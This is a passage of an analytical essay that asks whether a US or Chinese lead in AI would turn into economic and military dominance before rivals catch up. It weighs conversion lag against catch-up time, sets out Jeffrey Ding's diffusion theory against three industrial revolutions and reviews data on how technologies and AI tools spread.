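# Whether a lead in AI turns into economic and military dominance before rivals catch up

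## The question, and the steps between a better model and national power

The United States and China lead in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and many people in government and industry expect the country with the better AI to gain economic and military power over the other. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) defines national power as every resource and capability that a country can use to pursue its goals, whether diplomatic, informational, military or economic. An AI model is software, trained with large amounts of data and computing power, that can write programs, analyse documents, design parts or control machines. To turn the best model into national power, a country also needs chips to run it on, people who know how to use it, organisations willing to change around it, and factories to make what it designs. All of this takes time, during which rivals improve their own models.

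*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticizes the argument that America must loosen its AI rules to win. It traces that argument to one premise, that a country can turn an early advantage in AI into a lasting geopolitical edge. Whether the premise holds depends largely on how long the leader and the follower each take to complete the steps between a better model and national power.

### From a model to output, weapons and influence

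Conversion means turning better AI into more output, more weapons or more usable power over others. It starts with access to chips in data centres, because a trained model does nothing until it runs on them, and their supply limits how many copies can work at once. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, proposes measuring a country's "national inference compute", the sustained rate at which it can produce model output of a given quality. It also proposes measuring "compute mobilization latency", the time between a government's decision to turn computing to national purposes and when that capacity is running. A country whose computing is spread among many private owners might have plenty of it and still be slow to use it in a crisis.

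The next step after access is deployment, which requires someone to build products on the model and people to learn to work with them. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue for treating AI like earlier powerful technologies, sets out four stages: the model, the product, the user's learning, and the structural, organisational or legal changes that wide use may require. They think each stage has a speed limit. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gives self-driving cars as an example of a technology whose development required learning by doing, which took decades.

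Reorganising work tends to be slower than buying equipment. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, gives the example of electricity in factories. In a steam-driven plant, one central engine powered all the machines through shafts and belts. Electricity raised productivity only when owners changed the layout so that each machine had its own drive. Some organisations never make such changes. Air traffic control, in Narayanan and Kapoor's example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems this causes have become plain.

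Physical capital also takes time to build. A better battery design adds nothing to output until a plant makes the batteries. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, collects construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for chip plants and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. Even Binder (2026), who argues for a very fast buildout in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double once AI could do human work.

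Weapons also require procurement, testing and training. In his testimony to a US Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) pointed out that a military can be the first to field an advanced system yet slow to adopt it across its branches and units. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made the same point to Pruet and colleagues with the image of a man at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

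Slow procurement can also leave a country's weapons vulnerable to technology that advances faster than planners expected. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. The United States plans twelve Columbia-class nuclear submarines, which depend on being hard to find. In this scenario, before the last of them first went to sea, the science of finding submarines would have moved decades beyond what planners expected at the end of that boat's life.

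Some effects don't require every step in the chain. A cyberattack needs computing and skilled operators but no new factory, so its conversion lag may be a small fraction of the lag for a fleet of drones. A country that is behind can even gain influence. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the writer Dan Wang, who observes that Chinese models have found customers abroad, including some American technology companies, because their developers let anyone download them. Wang judges these models less sophisticated than the American ones.

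### Institutional and physical delays

Some of these delays are institutional and come from training people, writing and satisfying regulations, running a procurement programme, or reorganising a firm or ministry. Others are physical and come from making chips, generating power, building factories, opening mines and testing machines. The two kinds respond to different remedies. A government that feels threatened can suspend a licensing rule in days, but it cannot build a chip plant that quickly. More money and labour will usually speed up construction, but a profession that does not want to change its habits may change very little even after a great deal of money is spent on it.

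The distinction also affects how far better AI could shorten the delays. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems themselves, so a system cannot remove them by improving its own design. They therefore expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, and they warn against treating a new breakthrough or a disappointing product as evidence either way. AI seems more able to shorten physical delays, since robots under its control could supply the labour that construction and manufacturing need, but it could not shorten a test that requires running an engine for a thousand hours.

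In practice, engineering time is often hard to separate from other delays. Sytsma's construction times for a data centre, which range from fifteen months to five and a half years, cover both fast modular building and projects that regulators and suppliers hold up. Part of that difference therefore has nothing to do with engineering, and a country that issues permits quickly might avoid much of that delay without better technology.

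### When a lead matters

A capability lead is how far one country's best AI systems are ahead of another's, usually measured in months. The United States currently leads China by months. Conversion lag is the time it takes for a capability to have an economic or military effect at scale. Catch-up time is the time a rival needs to match a capability by developing, copying or buying it. Copying can be quick. The Modern War Institute at West Point says that research is published openly and that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are about three months behind the best systems.

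Two rivals are at near-parity when their capabilities are close enough that neither can dominate the other. The lead needed to end near-parity depends on how quickly each country can turn a model into industrial strength. A three-month lead might matter very little if that takes each of them ten years, and a good deal more if it takes ten weeks.

The most important comparison is between conversion lag and catch-up time. If the leader converts faster than its rival catches up, it will have the new factories or weapons while the rival still lacks the model behind them. If conversion takes longer than catching up, the rival will have matched the model and begun converting it before the leader gets the full benefit. The leader may still finish first, but its margin will depend on how much earlier it started and how fast it converts.

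Suppose the leader is six months ahead in AI models and needs four years to turn a given capability into industrial output. A rival that also needs four years will reach that output six months after the leader, but a rival that needs only three will reach it six months before, despite starting with the worse model. Davidson and MacAskill raise this possibility in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, where they ask whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to advanced AI but win the race to industrial dominance.

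The value of a head start depends on how fast the economy grows during it. A two-year lead means about 6 percent more output in an economy that grows at 3 percent a year, but four times the output in one that doubles every year, which is Binder's example. At that faster rate, a three-month lead would mean roughly 19 percent more output. If the rival starts later but then grows at the same rate, its output stays at the same fraction of the leader's.

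The ratio widens if the lead itself grows. AI that does AI research could have this effect, because the better system would also improve faster. A reader's comment on the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* adds that leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at an ordinary human pace, so a country advancing at a hundred times the normal speed would not lose its ideas a hundred times faster. The argument is good as long as the follower relies on people to do its copying, but it weakens once the follower has AI that can study the leader's products and repeat the work.

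### Two expectations about speed

On one view, advantage comes from wide adoption and builds up over decades. Ding, its best-known defender, treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, keeps improving, has uses in most industries and prompts further inventions there. Such technologies have often taken four or five decades to spread through society, so Ding argues that a country's diffusion capacity, its ability to spread a technology widely through its economy, matters more in the long run than its record of inventing things first. In his account, the country that sustains faster productivity growth becomes the leading economy and later turns its wealth into military and geopolitical strength. He told the Senate committee that his argument applies mainly to economic competition and less to military power, where being first to invent may matter more. Chinese policy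 appears to follow a similar logic. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.

On the other view, AI removes the human bottlenecks that made earlier buildouts slow. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, notes that a country can manufacture machines but has never been able to manufacture workers. AGI in control of robots would change that. Robots could then build more factories and more robots at an accelerating rate, known as an industrial explosion. Binder accepts that adoption will take time but calls a few years of it a rounding error, because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable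 when estimating the date of the explosion, but in a contest between two countries, adoption time should be compared with the leader's head start, and a few years is far longer than a lead of a few months. Binder gives a better reply elsewhere in the same essay, where he expects AI workers to enter the economy more like newly hired skilled labourers than like cars or railways.

Much of the disagreement is about how much of the work of adopting AI will be done by AI itself. In every earlier case, people had to learn the new technology, redesign the work and put up the buildings. Those cases remain the best guide to how long it will take to turn a better model into national power if managers, regulators, generals and unions still set the pace, but they are a poor guide if AI does most of this work.

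### What counts as winning

People who argue about AI leadership often have different gains in mind. The most modest is a temporary one, in which the leader has higher profits, faster growth or a better weapon until its rival catches up. Sytsma calls the head start that produces this gain a first-mover advantage, meaning a time-limited lead in capability, deployment or infrastructure.

A lasting advantage is one that ordinary competition does not erode. Sytsma calls a strong form of it decisive economic advantage, in which feedback widens the leader's economic gap until the follower can no longer restore balance. A small head start can meet this definition if it compounds, whereas a very large one that is shrinking does not. Sytsma also distinguishes the capacity to dominate from the political intention to do so, since a country might become far richer than its rival without trying to dominate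 it.

Dominance means that one country can impose its will on a rival in matters the rival considers vital, and the rival cannot effectively resist. Its extreme form is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", one large enough for "complete world domination". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first country to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would gain this advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, defends the belief in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) and thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI begins to improve itself rapidly.

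*Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives two reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would bring dominance. First, AI may improve so continuously that no single advance puts a country beyond the reach of a rival one step behind. Second, military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and a better model does not quickly supply them.

The atomic bomb shows how different these prizes can be. Roggeveen argues that getting the bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, but that coming second, third or fourth mattered much less in the Cold War. Wang draws on the same history to doubt that America could keep a monopoly on superintelligence, unless the advantage it gave were immediately decisive. In Binder's example, four times a rival's output would be an immense advantage, but it might not be enough to overcome a rival with nuclear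 weapons. Ding's leading economies became richer and stronger than their competitors but came nowhere near dominating the world. A person could agree with Ding about the past century and with Binder about the next one, and still think Aschenbrenner is wrong.

### The kinds of evidence

Past industrial revolutions and changes in weaponry are the only completed cases. They can show how long adoption took and which countries gained from it, but none involved a technology that could do the adopting itself. Measurements of today's models, users and factories can establish the size of the present lead and the pace of adoption, and give early warning if either changes. Engineering estimates use what industries now consume and build to calculate how fast machines could multiply if AI ran them, but don't address whether governments and owners would allow it. Growth models identify the conditions under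 which a gap between two countries closes or widens, but their inputs are uncertain. Sytsma, for example, had no precedent for measuring the strength of the feedback between using AI and improving it, and tried every value from zero to a dominant effect. Strategic theory, much of it from the nuclear age, deals with how a state might act when it expects a rival to pull ahead, including whether it would attack before that happened. Its application to advanced AI has so far relied on hypothetical cases.

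## What three industrial revolutions show about inventing and adopting

Much of the historical case for expecting a lead in AI to turn into dominance slowly comes from an article and a book by Ding, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, both published in 2024. He studied three industrial revolutions and concluded that countries came out ahead more by putting inventions to wider use than by inventing more than their rivals. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable in *Asia Policy*, praised the book but found gaps in it, some of which Ding conceded.

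### Two accounts of how countries rise

Ding wants to replace leading-sector theory, the view that countries rise by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. A review published by the IMF (2024) names the historian Paul Kennedy among those who popularized it. In this theory, a country's advantage comes from the profits made while an industry is new, when the few firms that know how to make its product can charge high prices and expand quickly. Most of that money goes to their home country. Once foreign firms learn the methods, prices fall and the advantage gradually disappears.

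Leading-sector theorists expect the largest gains early, while the industry is young and the monopoly lasts. Ding expects small gains at first and large ones decades later, because a general-purpose technology changes how most firms work only after many further inventions and after many people have learned to apply it.

Ding also disagrees about what gives one country an edge over another. He thinks a country gains its edge after several countries have the technology, by spreading it through its economy faster than the others do. If early profits matter most, as the opposing view holds, a government should help its firms reach the new product first and keep their methods from leaking abroad.

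The theories also differ on how much of the economy has to take part. Leading-sector theorists think a few industries can drive growth in the rest, while Ding thinks lasting growth has to come from many industries at once. Simple arithmetic supports his view. If an industry that makes up 5 percent of an economy doubles its productivity, national output rises by about 5 percent. A technology that raises productivity by only 10 percent across industries that make up 80 percent of the economy adds about 8 percent.

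Gains of this kind are slow, but they can change which country has the largest economy. If two economies start at the same size and one grows a percentage point a year faster, it will be about 10 percent larger than the other after ten years and almost 50 percent larger after forty.

Ding attributes some countries' faster adoption to skill infrastructure, meaning the schools, training and professional bodies that give many engineers the skills a general-purpose technology needs. One inventor can start a technology, but every mill or office that adopts it needs someone on site who can choose the equipment, fit it to the existing work and repair it. Shared training also makes methods more uniform, so a solution that works in one factory is more likely to work in the next. A government that agreed with Ding would spend more on training large numbers of competent engineers, while one that believed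 in leading sectors would put its money into research and exceptional talent.

The institutions that do this have changed over time. In his reply to the roundtable, Ding mentions night lectures at mechanics' institutes during Britain's industrial revolution and formal computer science degrees in the late twentieth century. In the Asia Experts Forum's *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he suggests that AI requires other routes into engineering, such as community colleges and skill certificates.

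### How Ding compared the theories

In *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers*, the Oxford thesis on which the book is based, Ding (2021) tested both theories against each revolution. He listed the industries a leading-sector theorist might pick and the technologies that might count as general-purpose. He then compared both theories with the record on timing, the source of the national edge and the breadth of growth, and looked at whether the winning country was better at training ordinary engineers. He also considered two other explanations: that foreign threats push governments to modernize, and that different kinds of market economy suit different kinds of innovation, an idea political scientists call varieties of capitalism.

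A new economic leader emerged in the British and American cases but not in the Japanese case, where leading-sector theorists had reason to expect one.

The lists of candidate leading sectors and general-purpose technologies overlap, which makes the theories harder to compare. Iron and steam, for example, are on both lists for the first industrial revolution. Scholars also disagree about which industries led each revolution, and the thesis sets out the industries they name. Identifying the most important technology therefore can't decide between the theories. The choice depends on whether a country gained mainly by making and selling the new product or by using it in the rest of its economy.

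### Britain, 1780 to 1840

Between about 1780 and 1840, Britain overtook France and the Netherlands to become Europe's leading economic power. The familiar explanation is the cotton textile industry, which grew very fast as machines such as the spinning jenny and the water frame let British mills produce yarn cheaply.

Ding's objection is partly about dates. *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), the Foundation for American Innovation's review of Ding's book, explains that British industrial output, and the efficiency with which the economy used its labour and capital, began to rise steeply only decades after those machines appeared. If cotton had driven the growth, the rise should have come sooner. A defender of the cotton story could answer that even a very fast-growing industry takes time to become large enough to noticeably affect national figures, so the dates alone don't settle the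 matter.

The breadth of the change is better evidence for Ding. He told ChinaTalk that the real driver was the gradual spread of iron machine-making and mechanization through the entire British economy. Iron machinery had uses in trades unrelated to textiles, and each new use needed mechanics who could build, install and maintain the machines.

Britain was good at producing such people. According to the thesis, skills for "diffused average technology" (ordinary good practice rather than the most advanced) were in short supply, and British institutions were better at widening the pool of mechanics. In Drezner's summary of the book, trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. France had the more celebrated engineering schools, but they trained a small elite, many of whom went to work for the state.

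### The United States, Germany and Britain, 1870 to 1914

Britain was the leading industrial economy in 1870, but the United States had passed it by 1914. Germany was also a contender, and it had a stronger claim than the United States to have mastered the newest science-based industry. In 1913 Germany supplied over 85 percent of the world's dyestuffs, according to Ding. Dyes were then the most advanced product of industrial chemistry. Even so, the United States took the lead in productivity across the whole economy.

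Ding credits this mainly to the way Americans made things. In the older method, a craftsman filed each part by hand until it fitted its neighbours, so a part from one gun or clock would not fit another. Machine tools, powered machines for cutting and shaping metal, could make parts so nearly identical that any of them would fit. Workers could then assemble a product quickly, and owners could repair it with spare parts. The method began in a few trades and spread to many others. Ding reports that the number of potential machine-tool users grew from 95,000 to almost 1.5 million. This figure is a better measure of how far the opportunity had spread than of how many workers actually had a machine.

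Electricity followed the same pattern. Germany was home to Siemens and AEG, two of the world's most important electrical firms, but in 1912 the United States produced more than twice as much electricity per head. This is strong evidence that America adopted electricity faster. It explains less about how America had passed Britain by then, because factories got most of their productivity gains from electricity later, after changing their layouts. For the years before 1914, the argument therefore has to rely mostly on machine tools.

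Even in chemistry, one country led in invention and another in use. Germany had the star scientists, but Wei and Solingen, in their account of the book, say the United States gained the advantage by scaling up basic chemical processes across many industries. Dyes were a small part of any economy, so a near-monopoly in them could make some firms very rich without adding much to national output.

According to the thesis, the shortage was again of ordinary engineers, this time mechanical ones, and America had better institutions for training them. The land-grant colleges, which Congress began to fund in 1862, taught practical subjects to far more students than an elite academy could take. Germany excelled at training research chemists, but this served a narrower purpose.

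How well this case supports Ding depends partly on the measure of success. His thesis describes America and Germany as both overtaking Britain, and Germany did pass Britain in industrial output before the First World War. A leading-sector theorist could fairly claim that as a success. The comparison shows that dominating a new industry was not enough to put Germany in first place, but it doesn't show that Germany gained little from it. The United States also had a huge domestic market, abundant coal and ore, and millions of immigrants. These helped it adopt machinery quickly, so it is hard to say how much of the result came from training engineers.

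### Japan, 1960 to 2000

By the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to become the world's leading economy. Its firms excelled in consumer electronics, semiconductors and computer hardware, the industries that seemed to matter most. Ding finds that Japan's leading sectors grew faster than those of the United States from 1960 to 1990. But in the 1990s Japan stopped catching up with the United States in output per head and productivity.

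Ding's explanation is that Japan made computers but did not spread them widely enough through its own economy. He told The Wire China that Japan fell far behind in computerization, and his thesis shows that gap widening in the same decade that its catching up stalled. According to Seow, a historian of technology, Ding's argument is that computers did not change Japan's services deeply enough to raise productivity at scale. The United States had a much broader base of software engineers and computer scientists, so its banks, shops and offices could find people to build the systems they needed.

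Japan is probably the most important of the three cases. Wei and Solingen note that in the earlier revolutions, countries with an early monopoly may also have tended to adopt widely, which would make the two causes impossible to separate. They point out that Japan separates them, because it had a monopoly-like position in new products without wide adoption, and it did not overtake.

There are other possible explanations for why America pulled ahead of Japan in the 1990s. American firms had by then taken control of the most profitable parts of the computer industry, with Microsoft's Windows running on Intel's processors. Scholars call this arrangement "Wintelism", and the thesis discusses it. A leading-sector theorist could therefore argue that America won because it regained the lead in the newest sector. But much of the American productivity boom occurred in industries such as retailing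 that bought computers rather than made them. Another explanation is that Japan's property and share prices collapsed at the start of the decade and left its banks with bad loans, which would have slowed growth however Japanese offices used computers.

### A wider set of countries

Because three cases are a small sample and all involve great powers, Ding added a statistical chapter on computerization in a larger group of countries. He found that countries with better skill infrastructure for software engineering also made wider use of computers. Drezner accepts that this quantitative evidence strengthens the thesis.

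The chapter tests the link between training and adoption, but it can't show that adoption leads to power, because most of the countries were never in a position to become the world's leading economy. Wei and Solingen make the related point in the roundtable that some countries are very good at spreading technology but never become dominant. It is also uncertain whether training leads to adoption or the reverse, since universities have more reason to teach software engineering in a country that already has many computers.

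In an earlier article, published in 2023, Ding compared America's rise before 1914 with the Soviet Union after the Second World War to show that a country's capacity to spread technology was a better guide to its prospects than its capacity to invent. The Soviet Union could put the first satellite into orbit while much of its industry used outdated methods. This case is useful because the Soviet Union, unlike Japan, was a military rival as well as an economic one.

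### Objections and replies

Drezner objects that people can recognize a general-purpose technology only after it has changed the economy. If so, the theory explains the past but does little to help a government choose what to support now. Green energy, for example, might turn out to have wider uses than AI, and would probably need different institutions to spread it. Ding answers that some scholars have found ways to identify such technologies early. The economist Sergio Petralia counts how many technical fields are represented among patents that use a technology's vocabulary. A high count suggests that the technology has wide uses, but it doesn't show how large the gains will be. AI's breadth of uses is already fairly clear, and people disagree mainly about the size and timing of the gains.

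Drezner also finds the book "devoid of politics". Faster adoption creates losers as well as winners, and he thinks Ding says little about how governments handle the losers, or why any politician would invest in something whose benefits arrive decades later. Wei and Solingen add that governments sometimes deliberately block a technology, citing recent American measures against renewable energy.

Ding concedes that the politics needs more study and offers a partial explanation. Policies that spread a technology benefit a large, scattered group of people, whereas support for a leading industry benefits a few firms that know exactly what they stand to gain. He suggests that decentralized science and training systems might respond better to changing demand for engineers. He notes that Congress, despite politicians' short horizons, passed the workforce programmes in America's CHIPS and Science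 Act, which will be a long-term investment if the government carries them out in full. He also thinks leaders can use the theory to see what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers. Beyond that, he says, putting the findings into practice is up to policymakers.

Wei and Solingen worry that Ding infers whether a country had good skill infrastructure from whether technology spread there. If so, saying that skill infrastructure caused the spread explains nothing. They would like him to say in advance which arrangements of schools, universities and firms ought to work. Ding accepts that he does not specify these arrangements. He replies that, although they have varied in form, they have served the same function of broadening engineering knowledge and making it more systematic.

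This reply doesn't fully remove the problem, since almost any institution in a successful country could be said to have served that function. The statistical chapter addresses the objection better, because researchers can count people trained in software engineering without knowing how many computers their country went on to use. A forecast about AI would need a similar measure, chosen before anyone knew which country had won.

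Kang thinks Japan was never likely to overtake the United States because it had too few people. He puts Japan's population at about a third of America's, which is too low; Ding's estimate of about half is closer. Even at half, Japan would have needed twice America's output per head to match its total output. China has roughly four times America's population, so it needs only a quarter of America's output per head. If Kang's explanation is right, Japan's failure is weak evidence about China's chances.

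Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size, because a large population has to be fed, housed and policed. He adds that Japan came closer to matching the United States than Kang acknowledges. In the early 1990s, Japan's output per head peaked at around 85 percent of the American level and its total output at 71 percent, whereas China's total is now around 65 percent.

But the two Japanese figures can't be on the same price basis. A country with half as many people and 85 percent of the output per head would have an economy about 43 percent as large. The higher figure presumably reflects the very strong yen of those years. By the lower figure, Japan was far from overtaking the United States, and Kang's point about size is stronger than Ding's reply suggests. The British case supports Ding better, since Britain overtook France with far fewer people.

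Kang also points to Japan's slow growth, which he blames on a complacent political culture that put off reform. Ding's reply does not address this explanation. Japan's economy grew by only about 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019. By Kang's figures, growth of 3 percent would have brought it to around $11 trillion by 2019 instead of $6.2 trillion. His explanation may overlap with Ding's, because a country that resists reform is also likely to be slow to reorganize its offices around computers. If so, training more software engineers might not have helped Japan very much.

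### When the technology can do the work of adoption

Ding's theory depends on engineers being scarce, as they were in 1990, when a computer could not write an office's payroll program. AI can already do some of this engineering. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and might drive its own diffusion. Ding does not address this question in his reply.

If AI could supply most of the skills, the shortage at the centre of his theory would largely disappear. Training a generation of engineers takes decades, but a firm can run another copy of an AI engineer as soon as it has the chips and electricity. Adoption would still require someone to find out how a particular hospital or factory really works, which often differs from what its manuals describe, and someone with authority to agree to change it. AI could help a great deal with finding out how the place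 works, but it has no obvious way to give itself the authority to change it.

Programming offers early evidence because using AI to write software requires no new construction and AI is unusually good at it. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimated how much new Python code was written by AI. In the United States, the share rose from nothing in 2020 to about 30 percent at the end of 2024. In Germany, France, India, Russia and China, it was between 12 and 24 percent. Less experienced programmers used AI more, but the Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code* reports that the productivity gains went to experienced developers, which widened the gap in skill.

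This supports Ding's argument, because if AI makes skilled people more productive but does little for others, a country with many skilled programmers gains more from the same model. But the data end in early 2025, when programmers usually had to direct the AI closely and catch its mistakes. Agents that carry out whole programming jobs may depend much less on the experience of the person using them. Repeating the study with these agents would better test whether AI can supply the skills needed to adopt it.

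*How do new technologies diffuse?*, from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, finds that newer technologies have spread faster than older ones and that the gap in use between advanced economies and other countries has narrowed. This is another reason to doubt the long lags in the three cases as a guide to AI, which may take less than four or five decades to spread even if people do all the work of adopting it.

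A shorter lag would not by itself refute Ding, because his theory is about which country adopts faster. If every country took four years instead of forty, the best adopter would still come out ahead, only sooner. The more serious difficulty is that in all three revolutions, rivals could obtain the main inventions long before any country had finished adopting them. Catch-up time was short compared with conversion lag, so it is not surprising that adoption decided the result. No industrial revolution has let the leader convert an invention into national strength before its rivals could obtain it. If AI made that possible, we could infer very little from the three cases about what would happen next.

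Much would then depend on who had access to the AI engineers. If rivals could download or buy systems nearly as good as the leader's, differences in national training would matter less, and chips, power and factories would matter more. That could hurt the United States, since Ding expects it to adopt AI better than China largely because of its skill infrastructure. If the leader kept its best systems to itself, it would have both the invention and the workforce to spread it. Being first would matter about as much as leading-sector theorists say, although the gains would reach most of the economy, as Ding expects.

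AI might also do nearly all the engineering while people keep the power to refuse it. Countries would then differ mainly in how willing their owners, unions, professions and ministries were to let the work change. Drezner finds these political conflicts missing from Ding's book.

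## How long adoption takes, for earlier technologies and for AI so far

Ding's three cases involve only a few great powers. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The delay varied widely between technologies and between countries, and it was shorter for newer technologies.

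Records rarely show when a technology reached a country, so economists infer the date from later use. A graph of a technology's use over time has much the same shape in every country, except that the curve starts later in some countries and levels off lower in others. The horizontal distance between two countries' curves gives the difference in their adoption lags, and the vertical distance gives the difference in how intensively they use the technology.

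Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, measured adoption lags and intensity of use separately for 25 technologies in 139 countries. They found that adoption lags in poor countries had moved closer to those in rich ones, while intensity of use had moved further apart. They attribute 80 percent of the widening income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820 to these changes. WIPO later extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average adoption lag of 41 years, with developing economies using a technology about half as intensively as advanced ones.

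These averages don't measure how long a leading country needs to turn a technology into output. Most countries in the samples got their technology from abroad, well after the leaders, which lengthens the average. But the averages cover only the time until a country starts to use the technology, and most of the economic gain may come decades after that.

AI reaches a new country almost at once, since a person needs only an internet connection to use it, so countries will differ mainly in how intensively they use it. Such differences tend to last. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries that rank high in the use of one technology usually rank high in others, which fits Ding's idea of diffusion capacity as a lasting trait. For a typical technology, the gap between countries closed by about 4 percent a year, which halves it in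 17 years. It closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

### Why factories waited for electricity

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But History News Network notes that an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. According to *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT*, which draws on the economic historian Paul David, electric lighting and motors did not reach the halfway point in their spread until the 1920s.

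At first, many owners replaced only the steam engine and kept the old layout, with several floors of machinery and belts that all ran at the same speed. This saved some fuel but didn't change how people worked. As in Ding's account, the large gains came only when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the machines in the order the work required.

David argues that factory owners waited because it did not pay to scrap a steam plant that still worked. For example, if an existing steam plant costs $10 per unit of product to run, and an electric plant would cost $8 to run plus $4 for its building and motors, the owner does better to keep the steam plant. A newcomer has to pay for a building either way, so if that adds $4 a unit for both kinds of plant, the newcomer will choose electricity. The speed of adoption therefore depends partly on how old a country's factories are and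 how many new ones it is building.

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, traced the change in American manufacturing from 1880 to 1930. Electric drive reduced the energy that machines needed, but more importantly, it let industry get more output from the same capital and labour. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that manufacturing productivity growth accelerated markedly after the First World War, about four decades after the first generating stations. The new factories saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour, across a wide range of industries.

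Offices should adopt AI faster than factories adopted electricity, because AI runs on computers that firms already own. Old software and procedures can still slow adoption, as existing steam plants slowed electrification, and a manufacturer that wants robots may have to rebuild its factory.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm costs money before it earns any. When a firm takes staff off their usual work to redesign it, the better methods they develop are valuable, but national accounts mostly don't count them as output. Measured productivity, which is output divided by the labour and capital used to produce it, therefore dips, then rises once the new methods raise output. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson coined the term "productivity J-curve" for this pattern.

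A firm might have 100 workers who make 100 units a year. If it assigns ten of them to redesign the work for two years, output falls to 90 units a year. In the third year the ten return to production, and the firm makes 120 units. Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and then rises by a third, even though the firm used its workers well throughout. The rise is also somewhat overstated, because it depends on two years of redesign work that statisticians did not record as investment.

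The large computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s appear to have raised productivity only where firms also reorganised their work, taught new skills and let more people make decisions, according to earlier research cited in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026).

People can use the J-curve to explain away almost any disappointing productivity figure. Flat productivity might mean that firms are making changes that will raise productivity later, or that there is not much to gain. Data on the hours that firms spend on retraining and redesign would help to tell these apart, as would signs that productivity has already recovered among the earliest adopters. The J-curve also makes current output a poor guide to which of two rival countries is further along in adoption, since the one that is reorganising more might temporarily look worse.

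### Trying AI, using it and producing more with it

Surveys that ask people whether they use AI show high adoption. In August 2024, about two years after the first mass-market products, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI. Personal computers took three years to reach 20 percent. But most people used AI infrequently, and it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor stress this difference between how many people use AI and how much they use it, in a passage that AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes and disputes. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a computer was expensive, while trying a chatbot costs little or nothing.

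The same survey estimated the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range are exactly a quarter of the share of work hours that involve AI, so the estimate amounts to assuming, without measuring output, that people produce a quarter more in an hour with AI than in an hour without it.

Use has grown since then. By the end of 2025, AI assisted with 5.7 percent of work tasks, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). If we treat tasks as hours and apply the same factor of one quarter, productivity would be about 1.4 percent higher than without AI. That would be a large effect for such a new technology, but spread over three years it would be hard to distinguish from the usual ups and downs in productivity.

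Business surveys can mislead in a similar way. If an agency asks only whether a firm uses AI, it counts a firm where one clerk drafts letters with AI the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around it.

Programmers are far ahead of most other workers in using AI. In a 2026 survey cited by He and colleagues, over 70 percent of developers said they used AI daily. Activity logs show that in early 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, signed or wrote more than 5 percent of the public changes on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*). The real share is almost certainly higher, because developers often submit AI's work under their own names.

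Evidence that people produce more with AI is less consistent. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials covering 4,867 developers, some of whom got a tool that suggested code as they typed. Developers given the tool completed 26 percent more tasks, with an uncertainty range of about 6 to 46 percent. He and colleagues also list a result in which experienced open-source developers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI, and a public-sector study that found no significant change. The tools in these trials were much weaker than today's agents, which can take on a whole programming task.

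### What happened when programmers wrote more code

The software industry has had capable AI tools and willing users for longer than any other industry, and it needs no new factories to adopt them. The lag between AI tools becoming capable and producing economic gains should therefore be among the shortest in the economy.

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output with AI within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before they become part of the product. The company had set no limit on spending on AI tools. Its developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so the company met the target in the tenth month.

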